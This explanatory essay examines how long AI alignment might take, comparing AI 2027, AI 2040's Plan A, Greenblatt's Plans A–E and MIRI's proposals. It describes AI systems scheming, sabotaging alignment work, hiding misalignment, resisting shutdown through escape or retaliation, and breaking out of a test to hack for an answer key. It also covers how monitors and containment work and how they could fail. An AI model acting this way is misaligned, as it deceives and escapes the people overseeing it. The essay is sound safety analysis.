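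Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control. In this ending, people live well for another two years while AIs run more and more of the economy, the government and the military. In mid-2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, disputes this part because he expects defenses to improve too. Most of the risk in this ending comes from a few months in late 2027.

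In the race ending, Agent-4 also solves an alignment problem within weeks, but the problem is how to make a successor serve Agent-4. On AXRP, Lifland guessed that Agent-4 puts at least 1,000 times as much thought into this as human researchers would, after adjusting for quality. He added that it may also be easier for an AI to pass on its own goals than for humans to instill different ones. Agent-4's success is therefore only weak evidence that humans could align an AI in a similar time, even with a lot of AI labor.

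### The arithmetic behind three months

*AI 2027* includes a remark that hundreds of top human researchers would need "many years" to do the slowdown's alignment work alone. It gives no number, but the progress multiplier suggests one. Three months at Safer-1's multiplier of 20 is equivalent to 60 months, or five years, of ordinary research. If the work takes longer than that at human speed, or AI helps less, three months isn't enough:

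| Work needed at human speed | Time at a multiplier of 20 | Time at 5 | Time at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 months | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| 10 years | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |
| 20 years | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |

Five years is a low reading of "many years", and the story has most of the work on Safer-2 happening in a single month. At a multiplier of 20, one month is equivalent to only 20 months of research. Fitting five years of work into that month would require a multiplier of 60.

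The remark covers the whole process, however, and the later steps go much faster. If each system's multiplier stays constant until the next system arrives, the three months with Safer-1 equal five years of research, the month with Safer-2 almost six, and the two months with Safer-3 about 33. Of the roughly 44 years of research before Safer-4, only the first five happen before OpenBrain has an aligned system. The other 39 depend on AIs that humans have decided to trust, and for most of that time humans can't read the reasoning of the system doing the work.

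All of this also assumes that the multiplier for capabilities research applies to alignment research. Researchers can usually show that a new algorithm works by its higher score on a test, but a model that seems aligned may only have learned to look that way. In the slowdown, humans therefore still have to read the experiment reports, argue about them and decide what to believe. If this makes up a tenth of five years of work and can't go any faster, it takes six months. The rest takes almost three more at a multiplier of 20, so the total is nearly nine months instead of three.

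Alignment research could also speed up more than capabilities research does. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that cheap, skilled AI labor helps most in fields that need a lot of thinking and relatively little compute, which is how they explain why Agent-4 makes so much progress on interpretability. Capabilities research often has to wait for large experiments. If alignment research can rely on small ones, its multiplier could be higher than 20. But this advantage would be greatest for work that AIs can check themselves, and OpenBrain can't rely on Safer-1 to do the checking.

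Safer-1's multiplier of 20 is less extreme than some others in the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that multipliers above about 25 require an AI much better than the best humans at choosing and interpreting experiments. Safer-1 doesn't quite need to be that good, which makes it more believable that humans could follow its work. A multiplier of 20 would still be far beyond the modest speedups that companies saw in 2026.

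### What the delay costs

The *alignment tax* is the extra time, money or lost capability involved in making a system aligned. OpenBrain first incurs it when it replaces a model that has a multiplier of 70 with one that has a multiplier of 20. It returns to roughly Agent-4's October performance in January, about three months later. Its *lead time*, or how long it could stop advancing before a competitor caught up, was only two months. By December, OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar capability.

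OpenBrain recovers because the US government intervenes. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times what DeepCent has. By February, Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model. American cyberattacks also slow China's progress by 40%.

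This rescue requires a lot of cooperation in very little time. The heads of the five companies agree not to sue and to accept nominal payments for their compute in return for a place in the merged project. DeepCent also makes a mistake that eventually helps OpenBrain. It suspects its model is misaligned but can't risk falling behind, so it chooses an alignment method that barely slows it down and doesn't work.

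The slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. With a multiplier of 5, the first five years' worth of alignment work alone would have taken a year. DeepCent would have caught up with OpenBrain after two months and had another ten to pull ahead. More compute might have made up some of the difference, but the story would need a much larger American advantage or an agreement with China, which the two governments fail to reach in December.

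### Objections to the slowdown ending

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a detailed response by the researcher Max Harms. Harms praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic one. Harms writes that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

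One of these is that Agent-4 waits for the humans to shut it down. Harms expects it to have read *AI 2027*, foresee the committee's vote, and either escape from OpenBrain's datacenters beforehand or set up retaliation in case of a shutdown. On AXRP, Lifland gave reasons for it to stay. The leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would probably fall behind the ones still inside, and people would unite against it if they noticed the escape. By staying, it could gain influence over the company and then the government. But Lifland thought escape might make sense for an AI that couldn't align its successor to itself, since it would lose either way. The slowdown also depends on OpenBrain noticing Agent-4's scheming, which Kokotajlo and colleagues concede could easily fail to happen.

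Harms also doubts that people would coordinate so well. Political leaders are used to managing humans, so they would probably ask for better oversight of Agent-4 instead of a different kind of AI. If one country rolled back its models, its rival would overtake it, and if both did, enthusiasts would take the models elsewhere. Harms expects the leading American companies to stay less than two months apart, so OpenBrain might not have a two-month lead to give up.

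The technical objection is to how OpenBrain finds Safer-2. Harms approves of having the model reason in English and of not training it to make that reasoning look good. But if researchers keep discarding models that seem unsafe, they are still selecting for models that seem safe, and some of those will be better at hiding their misalignment. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of the training methods they try produce an aligned model and that they catch 90% of the misaligned models. Out of 100 attempts, five aligned models and about ten misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has only about a one-in-three chance of being aligned. If they catch 99%, the chance is 84%. Trying many methods quickly is therefore safe only if the researchers are very good at detecting misalignment.

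Kokotajlo and colleagues accept much of this criticism. *AI 2027* says that the slowdown isn't a recommendation, that they don't endorse many of the choices in it, and that it makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". They present it as their best guess at how people could muddle through with some luck, and Lifland agreed in the interview that it needs more luck than people should count on. The three months are therefore closer to a best case than to a central estimate.

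Kokotajlo and colleagues included the slowdown ending partly to challenge people who are more optimistic. They write that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like it, and they would like both companies to publish their own scenarios. Based on conversations with people at the leading companies, they say in a footnote that they think most of those people don't expect to need a slowdown at all.

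## Why AI 2040 allows a decade

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a second scenario in which alignment takes years instead of months. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal, known as Plan A, to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

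The ten years are a compromise between the time alignment research might need and the time the deal is likely to last. They aren't an estimate of how long alignment takes.

### Ten years of delay, five years of pause

The deal delays superintelligence by a decade, but AI keeps improving for about half of that time. The two countries pause only around 2035, when AIs are at about the level of the top human experts.

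| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2028 or 2029 | An American president decides to seek a deal with China |
| 2030 | The means of verifying the deal are in place; without a deal, superintelligence would arrive at about this time |
| Early 2030s | The two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities step by step |
| About 2035 | They pause at the level of top human experts |
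| 2038 | Alignment becomes a science |
| 2040 | Humans hand control to aligned AIs, and superintelligence follows |

Summaries often conflate the delay and the pause. For example, in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to both scenarios, says the expert-level AIs work on alignment for about ten years, but the scenario's dates give them only about five.

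Even five years includes some slack. In a LessWrong discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, one reply said that the scenario relies on expert-level AIs solving alignment adequately within a couple of years, and that it would stretch over more years if they needed longer. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

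The year 2040 is also a doubtful date for robust alignment. In the scenario, people by then trust the expert-level AIs enough to give them control, but aligning a superintelligence is harder. Scott Alexander admits on Astral Codex Ten that superintelligence follows soon after the handover only to keep the story moving. He would give the AIs until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure.

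If the gap starts in 2030, when a race would have produced superintelligence, it therefore lasts at least ten years, unless the AIs solve the harder problem as quickly as they do in the story. The deal stops people from building the dangerous system during the gap but doesn't shorten it. One could also argue that nobody can build such a system while the two governments control nearly all the chips. In that case the gap starts only when the deal fails or someone gets around it, and if neither happens before alignment is ready, there is no gap.

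### How the pause is supposed to produce alignment

The deal works by controlling chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can decide where new ones go. They trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centers, then move them to sites that the other side can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten. AI companies keep training models and selling access to them, but they must publish their research and stay under the shared ceiling.

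AIs at the level of top experts are useful enough to do alignment research and, the authors hope, still weak enough to contain. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two of the six authors, explain this choice in a supplement on alignment, which they call a very rough draft. They wrote it mainly for a single company with a lead of one to twelve months, but much of the reasoning also applies here. According to the summary in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, developers should wait to pause until AIs could automate both AI research and safety research, because a later pause gives researchers more capable AI assistants. Building even more capable AIs before pausing probably wouldn't speed up the work, because humans would still have to understand the results before relying on them.

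Greenblatt and Larsen write that a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome for that company, even if it follows their advice. This fits the view that a lead of a few months isn't enough.

Since the expert-level AIs may be misaligned, Plan A relies mainly on *control*, which means preventing even a misaligned AI from doing serious harm. Astral Codex Ten describes data centers where outside connections are so slow that copying an AI over the network would take decades, and where guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything each AI does and report suspicious behavior to humans, while security teams keep attacking the defenses to find weaknesses. Without a race, companies also have little reason to build AIs whose reasoning humans can't read.

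The AIs' first job is to help make AIs that do honest alignment research. A contained AI could still hand over work that looks good but is wrong, either on purpose or because it wants approval. Researchers therefore use whatever they can check to improve the AIs' training, and trust the AIs with more as the evidence gets stronger. After that, billions of AIs do tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work. In the best case, they replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it will accept correction.

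The *handoff* comes at the end of this process, when humans entrust AI systems with developing and aligning their successors. If alignment looks too hard for that, Greenblatt and Larsen suggest copying human minds into software, so that trusted people could work at AI speed. They guess, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years with powerful AI and a massive effort, about as long as the pause.

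The step from contained AIs to trusted ones is the least certain part of the plan. Guards and slow connections can stop an AI from leaving a building, but they can't show whether its research is right. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 sabotages alignment work from inside the company's data centers. Plan A makes such sabotage harder, because independently trained AIs check each other and humans have years to read the results instead of weeks. But the checking works only if the AIs don't all share the same flaw, and companies that publish all their training methods may well build similar AIs.

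### Kokotajlo's estimates of the required time

Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in late July 2026 that a few months probably aren't enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AIs, and that it will probably take more than a year. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans did all the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking 100 times as fast, could finish in a few years.

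That last estimate of three to five years of research leaves out at least half the time, because it starts once there are aligned AI researchers, and producing them is a large part of the problem. In the scenario, nobody has AIs this capable until about 2035, so the total from 2030 is eight to ten years.

The estimates also imply that either the problem is enormous or most of the AIs' speed is wasted. At 100 times human speed, each of a billion AIs would do 300 years of thinking in three years. If humans alone would need thirty years, the AIs speed up alignment research only tenfold. Both explanations are possible, since experiments and human checking could slow the AIs down. *AI 2027* is far more optimistic, since OpenBrain gets its first aligned system after the equivalent of about five years of ordinary research.

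Kokotajlo expects a long process mainly because failures can stay hidden. His interviewer asked why developers can't keep fixing problems as they appear. The interviewer's example was an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key, a problem OpenAI will presumably fix. Kokotajlo replied that a smart enough AI might realize it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to, so developers wouldn't see anything to fix until it was too late.

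Delays also add up. Kokotajlo expects there could be several new kinds of AI before superintelligence, each with many training runs and many changes to the training. Developers will probably have to halt several times to reassess, and may have to restart some training runs with a different design. As a made-up example, four delays of six months each would add two years.

He also expects an alignment tax, which he compares to the cost of putting seat belts and airbags in a car. For example, an aligned model may need more compute and so take longer to train. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

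These reasons support "more than three months" much better than they support any particular number of years, and Kokotajlo doesn't derive a figure from them. Part of his case is that most things, especially deep unsolved problems, take more than three months. That is a fair reason to distrust a very short estimate, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two years and twenty.

Overall, he thinks people will not solve these problems in time. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and he thinks AIs would probably turn on humans under current conditions. He expects alignment to succeed only if the world follows something like Plan A and does it really well.

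AI 2040 gives such a plan a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these figures imply about a 4–17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Greenblatt has separately estimated the risk for Plan A and four weaker plans.

### What limits the delay

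If more time makes alignment more likely, AI 2040 needs a reason not to wait fifty years. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten considers the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly. The nuclear arms treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades, until tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander concludes that the countries should aim to get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

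If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than if it had never paused. Chips keep accumulating during the deal, so a new race might start with 10 or even 100 times as much compute, as Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, and takeoff would be even faster. Plan A is meant to prevent this by making new data centers easy to destroy. Each country could have a kill switch for the other's chips, or they could build in third countries, with American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's new chips without attacking its territory. But nobody can destroy published research, so many more companies would know how to build frontier AI than before the deal.

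The inspectors also won't find every chip. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, so a cheating government might keep 1.5% of its chips and secretly train a military AI. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, while the world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, a reader inferred that the covert project would reach superintelligence around 2044.

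If that's right and alignment is ready in 2040, there are four years to spare. That margin depends on how much the secret researchers can learn from everyone else, and Plan A requires companies to publish. To limit this help, AI 2040 calls for most progress to come from more compute, which a covert project lacks, rather than from better algorithms. It also predicts that lie detectors and better monitoring will rule out a covert project by 2040. One commenter pointed out that most of the hidden chips would break after about five years of use, which would make a long secret project harder.

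Training gets cheaper over time. A model that needs a data center the size of a city today might eventually need only the hardware of a university department, and then inspectors could not find everyone able to train it. According to Astral Codex Ten, this will probably become pressing within a few decades. A more worried commenter on LessWrong calculated that, if chips and algorithms improved at their usual rates, a five-year pause would reduce the cost of a $1 billion training run to between $1 million and $10 million. Plan A would slow algorithmic progress, so the real drop should be smaller, but the calculation suggests that a long pause would need strict limits on research as well as on chips.

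Alexander adds that waiting also carries risks, because nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers continue while people work on alignment, and advanced AI might help prevent them. As alignment improves, the risk from AI falls, until further delay does more harm than good. He thinks this argument allows a somewhat longer delay than the others do, but still decades rather than centuries.

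Of these limits, only the covert project comes with a detailed calculation. The others are judgments, and a few nuclear agreements are weak evidence for how long an AI treaty would last. Most of the limits matter much less after the handoff, because aligned AIs could then enforce the deal and keep humans from starting a nuclear war. That is why Alexander is willing to wait until 2100 for superintelligence but wants trustworthy expert-level AIs by about 2040.

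### Objections to Plan A

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, begins his list of the most common criticisms with the claims that America would never do it and that China would never do it. *AI 2040* largely concedes the point about America. It assumes a wise American government for the sake of the story and describes what that government should do. It tries harder to make China's behavior realistic. China's leaders have similar fears about AI, and since China is behind, a deal that guarantees a tie would be an improvement.

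One critic replied that a deal could be good for China but bad for its leaders, who would lose power as ordinary citizens became rich. Another commenter answered that these leaders would be in far more danger if the United States got superintelligence first. That argument is reasonable, but it requires the leaders to believe that superintelligence is close. AI 2040's estimate of 5–20% already reflects much of this doubt.

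Other critics doubt that humans would remain in charge during the pause. One found it hard to take seriously a world in which millions of human-level AIs have worked for years and people can still choose whether to hand over power. Someone replied in the AI Futures Project discussion that if control stopped working before AIs reached the level of top experts, the countries would have to pause at a lower capability level. This would be safer, but the AIs would be worse at alignment research, so the pause would probably have to last longer. A few extra years would use up the margin over a covert project.

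A more fundamental problem is that someone could publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Controlling the large data centers would then no longer be enough, and the delay could end almost immediately. One critic in the LessWrong discussion thinks this will probably happen if researchers can keep communicating freely.

In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan replied that sudden design improvements that work with far less compute than frontier models use have been rare. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so small groups couldn't easily make it on their own. The authors also expect the publication rule to slow research, because companies have less reason to look for better algorithms if competitors can copy them immediately. But the rule might instead attract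 researchers, many of whom want to publish. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come from regulation.

Past experience probably understates the risk of such a discovery, because in AI 2040 huge numbers of expert-level AIs do research for years. AI 2040 also acknowledges that solving alignment probably requires some progress on algorithms. Even a hypothetical 3% chance each year would add up to about 26% over ten years.

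A draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is stricter. Its *Article VIII* would restrict research on more efficient ways to develop AI, on training with consumer hardware and on kinds of AI beyond machine learning. But secrecy has risks too, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing. The deal would then depend on both choosing not to. The AI Futures Project is open to stronger restrictions if there is enough political support, but worries that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

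Regulators may also be unable to slow algorithmic progress much. One critic imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its AI smarter. Other companies copy the technique before an overworked American agency has contacted its Indian counterpart, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over a slightly worse score on a safety test. The critic doubted that such regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. If nothing else slowed AI down, a twofold slowdown would stretch a takeoff of one to three years to two to six years, well short of a decade.

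The same critic would rather destroy many of the existing chips and the factories and machines that make them. Physical equipment is easier to control than ideas, and the critic estimated that if the deal failed, rebuilding the industry and training frontier AI again would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate another deal. The AI Futures Project thinks this could be at least as good as Plan A, but is concerned about cheating. A secret project with 100,000 chips could gain a decisive advantage in a world that had given up powerful AI, whereas it would gain little if everyone else had powerful AI too.

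## Plans that tie takeover risk to lead time

Nine months before *AI 2040* came out, one of its authors, Greenblatt (2025), estimated how the risk of an AI takeover varies with the time available for safety work. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* describes five situations with progressively less political will to deal with the danger, and correspondingly less lead time. He put the risk of takeover at 7% in the first situation and 75% in the last.

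### Five plans and the time each one provides

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | How they would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
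| D | A small team inside the company | Little or none | Getting safety research out of the AIs with limited compute, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Little or none | Trying to increase political will |

The time in Plan C is the company's lead over its competitors. The ten years in Plan A come from an agreement to go slowly, like the one in *AI 2040*. In Plan D, according to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the company might keep training more capable AIs while its safety team can do nothing about it. In that case, any lead the company has does little for safety.

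Greenblatt's lead times for Plans B and C are close to some estimates from MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They expected that if both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

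Greenblatt concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, and he emphasized the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. The risk in Plan A is less than a tenth of that in Plan E, but *AI 2040* gives Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening. At those odds, eliminating Plan A's remaining 7% risk would lower the overall risk by 0.35 to 1.4 percentage points. Making Plan A more likely could lower it more. If Greenblatt's figures are right, moving two percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by about 1.4 points.

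The 7% is itself a judgment, and only about half of Kokotajlo's 15% for total catastrophe under Plan A.

### How much of the difference is due to time

Takeover risk is 68 percentage points lower in Plan A than in Plan E, or about seven points for each of the ten extra years of lead time. The extra time can't be credited with the whole reduction, because the plans differ in many other ways. In Plan A, governments also spend heavily on safety, restrain competitors and accept large sacrifices to avoid a takeover. In Plan E, hardly anyone is trying to prevent one, and that might not change with another ten years.

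Separating the effects of care and time would require knowing the risk for careful people with no time and for careless people with plenty. The table below gives three sets of invented numbers for those two cases. Only the numbers in the first and last rows are Greenblatt's.

| Situation | If time matters most | If care matters most | If both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great care, ten years (Plan A) | 7% | 7% | 7% |
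| Great care, almost no time | 65% | 15% | 65% |
| Little care, ten years | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Little care, almost no time (Plan E) | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All three columns fit Greenblatt's two estimates equally well, but they have very different implications for delay. In the first column, it is worth delaying even a careless company. In the second, a delay achieves little unless the company also changes how it behaves, and a careful company can do well without a delay.

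Some evidence favors the third column. Greenblatt and Larsen are pessimistic about even a responsible company with a lead of up to a year, which suggests that care isn't enough. Time isn't obviously enough either, since AI companies have had years to work on aligning superintelligence and MIRI's *The Problem* describes their efforts as minimal. Both pieces of evidence are limited, because the responsible company also lacks government help and MIRI has long been one of the industry's harshest critics.

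The difficulty of alignment may also vary between the plans. Governments might agree to wait ten years mainly after a frightening incident, such as a company catching its AI preparing to escape. If such incidents are more common when alignment is hard, Plan A would be used in harder cases, and ten years would do more good in an average case than the 7% suggests. But a slow takeoff gives governments more time to reach an agreement and researchers more time to learn from weak systems. Plan A would then be used in easier cases, and some of its low risk would not be due to the agreement.

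A company can also use its lead time to build political will. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend that the leading company use some of its AI labor to buy more time, for example by developing technology to verify international agreements or by demonstrating the risks to governments. If a company with a three-month lead convinces the US government to step in, it moves from Plan C to Plan B. Persuading the government would make those three months far more valuable than the safety research that fits into them.

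A better estimate would vary only the lead time, for instance by giving the risk for the same careful company with leads of two, six and twelve months. Without such estimates, Greenblatt's figures support the claim that a cooperative world with ten years is much safer than a reckless one with none, but a government can't use them to work out how much one more year would reduce the risk.

### How a company would spend a short lead

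The Plan C roadmap that Greenblatt and Larsen wrote for *AI 2040* assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months, a somewhat wider range than Greenblatt's earlier one. The first of its four phases is preparation, which has already begun and lasts until AI roughly triples the effective labor going into AI research. From then on, AIs are very useful for safety work but could also cause serious trouble if they are scheming. In the second phase, the company keeps making them more capable and uses little of its lead.

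The third phase is the pause. By default, it starts when AIs could automate AI research and safety research, and it ends at the handoff. The company hands off at about the same level of general capability as when it paused, because AIs that can do all the relevant work can manage the rest of takeoff much faster than humans can.

The company should consider pausing earlier if it can't safely contain AIs that capable, although Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some of this risk to save time for later. It can also pause earlier if it has an unusually large lead. If China's progress comes mostly from stolen American models, slowing down early gives up almost none of the lead, because China slows down too. American companies could then match the pace China would set on its own.

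How much safety research fits into the pause depends on how much AI speeds it up. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Larsen's 80% range for the speedup of AI research at this point is 5 to 100 times. Greenblatt expects safety research to speed up less. In one estimate covering an earlier period, he raised the speedup of AI research to the power of 0.6. Applying that rule to the pause gives these amounts of ordinary, human-speed safety research:

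| Speedup of AI research | Speedup of safety research | Work done in a 2-month pause | Work done in a 9-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 5 months | 2 years |
| 15 | 5.1 | 10 months | 4 years |
| 100 | 16 | 2.6 years | 12 years |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic. Greenblatt expects safety research to fall further behind as AIs become more capable, because it will be hard to get their best work while guarding against them. Even the most favorable case gives only about twelve years of work, and Kokotajlo thinks a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough. A short lead could be enough if alignment turns out to be easier than he thinks, or if AIs help with safety research more than this rule implies.

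The company can't use its whole lead for the pause, because the AIs that take over the work also need time. They have to build more capable successors that are still aligned, which may take longer than building successors recklessly. Suppose a company has a nine-month lead, pauses for six months and then takes 25% longer over each step than its competitor. The competitor would need 15 months to close the remaining three-month gap. If the company had paused for eight months, the competitor would catch up in five. Most takeoff models put superintelligence at least a year after takeoff starts, so five months could easily be too few.

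The amount of lead time to save also depends on competitors. If aligning an AI takes few extra resources, the leader can share its method, and others will probably use it. If it takes many, competitors in a hurry won't use it, and the leader has to outrun them, persuade governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore weigh signs that the AIs are scheming, which favor a longer pause, against the strength of competitors, which favors a shorter one.

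They don't expect companies to follow this schedule. They guess that companies will build more capable AIs too quickly but hand off too late, because people want to stay involved. There may never be a deliberate handoff, and humans would just become too slow to keep track of what the AIs are doing. In that case, a company could have a lead of several months and use none of it to pause.

A company could escape the time limit by letting its competitors overtake it. It would stop improving its AIs, put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whoever takes the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen think this might be the right thing to do, but they think chief executives are very unlikely to accept it. The new leader might also fail to use the results.

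Another option is whole brain emulation, which means copying human minds into software. Greenblatt and Larsen very roughly guess that this would take three to five years, assuming a project that might cost trillions of dollars and use government powers to go faster. Plan B provides one to three years, which barely reaches the low end of that estimate, so emulation seems very hard in Plan B and almost hopeless in Plan C. Of Greenblatt's five plans, only Plan A clearly has room for it, and that plan again combines the most time with the most money and government support.

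### Proposals for a halt of decades

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a much longer wait than Greenblatt does. Under their plan, an agreement led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence for "potentially decades". The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, somewhat below the scale of several near-frontier models in 2025, and restrict research on better algorithms.

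They don't calculate how long alignment will take. They argue that nobody knows how hard it is, so governments should prepare for a long halt, which they can always shorten. They think a five-year pause "might reduce risk substantially" but might not be enough. They add that unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power would take years to address even if someone solved alignment quickly.

MIRI is more pessimistic in *The Problem*, saying that aligning superintelligence could easily take multiple generations of researchers. It doubts that a well-funded crash program would work, because too few experts can recognize a bad solution. Whoever runs the program would have to find those experts among many people with strong incentives to exaggerate how promising their own ideas are, and be willing to reject every proposal at first. More money can't fix this quickly, but the field might be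 able to train enough people in a few decades.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the nonprofit ControlAI published in October 2024, has a more definite number, 20 years. It begins with national laws and institutions meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for that long. International institutions would then keep these measures from collapsing under rivalry between countries, and scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design. The 20 years are the intended length of the ban, not an estimate of how long the science will take, which could be more or less.

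A ban is hard to maintain for that long if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall about 240-fold in five years, 59,000-fold in ten and 3.5-billion-fold in twenty. Progress can also come in jumps that give inspectors little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

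The agreement also has no guaranteed length. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), member countries would hold a review conference every three years, and any of them could leave with 12 months' notice. The others could use those months to make sure the departing country can't build superintelligence. Still, a thirty-year halt would have to survive about ten reviews and many changes of government.

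It's also unclear how the halt would end. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods work. But MIRI also argues that many of the problems with superintelligence don't appear in weaker systems. If so, researchers could build an impressive record on the AIs that the agreement allows and still not know, even after more decades, whether their methods would work on the ones it bans.

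### Whether AI labor could replace the decades

The usual reply to these proposals is that AIs could do the research much faster. A halt that stops short of AIs able to automate research gives up most of that help, while Plan A is designed to use it, so a year under Plan A could produce more research than a year under such a halt. If alignment needs thirty years of human research, AIs that speed it up sixfold can finish during the five-year pause in *AI 2040*. Under Greenblatt's rule, those AIs would have to speed up AI research about 20 times, which is well within Larsen's range. If alignment needs sixty years, or roughly two generations, the same rule requires a speedup of about 60 times, which is still within the range but by a much smaller margin.

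Scher and colleagues accept that automated alignment research might work if companies became far more cautious, but consider it an irresponsible gamble. The first AIs able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. The AIs would also have to be either already aligned or safe to use despite being misaligned, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of either. Unless AIs can also be trusted to judge proposals, using them would worsen the shortage of experts that worries MIRI, because AIs can produce proposals much faster than people can.

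Much therefore depends on whether AIs become good at alignment research before they become too dangerous to use. If they do, a few years with such AIs could advance alignment more than decades with weaker ones. A strict halt might slow progress on alignment, because researchers would have no advanced models to study. If AIs become too dangerous first, Plan A's timetable would become more like MIRI's.

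The two sides are closer on the risk if nobody makes an effort. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response, and Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover at 75% in Plan E. They differ more over how much risk would remain after ten careful years, which affects how long it makes sense to wait. Suppose an agreement has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse brings back the 75% risk. The chance of a collapse over a second decade is about 10%, so waiting that long carries a risk of about 7%. If the first decade has already reduced the risk to Greenblatt's 7%, waiting another ten years gains nothing, even if it solves alignment completely. But if the risk is still 50%, waiting could reduce it to about 7%.

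## What AI developers have said and done about their timetables

Greenblatt's shorter plans depend on how the leading AI companies use their time, and some of them have published dates. Anthropic has given dates for both a dangerous system and part of a remedy. OpenAI has a date for automating AI research, and Google DeepMind has called powerful AI plausible by 2030, but neither seems to have a current date for alignment.

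### Anthropic's dates

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that interpretability research would produce an "MRI for AI", a scan of a model's inner workings that could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced systems. He wrote that he would bet strongly on the field getting there within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", AI with the combined ability of a whole country of brilliant people, could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of three to nine years:

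| Country of geniuses arrives | Scan ready in 2030 | Scan ready in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 years | 9 years |
| 2027 | 3 years | 8 years |

This probably overstates the gap he expected, because "as soon as" gives an early date for the danger, while "within" allows the scan to arrive before 2030. In a later interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he put the country of geniuses just a few years away. If it arrives in 2029, the gap is one to six years.

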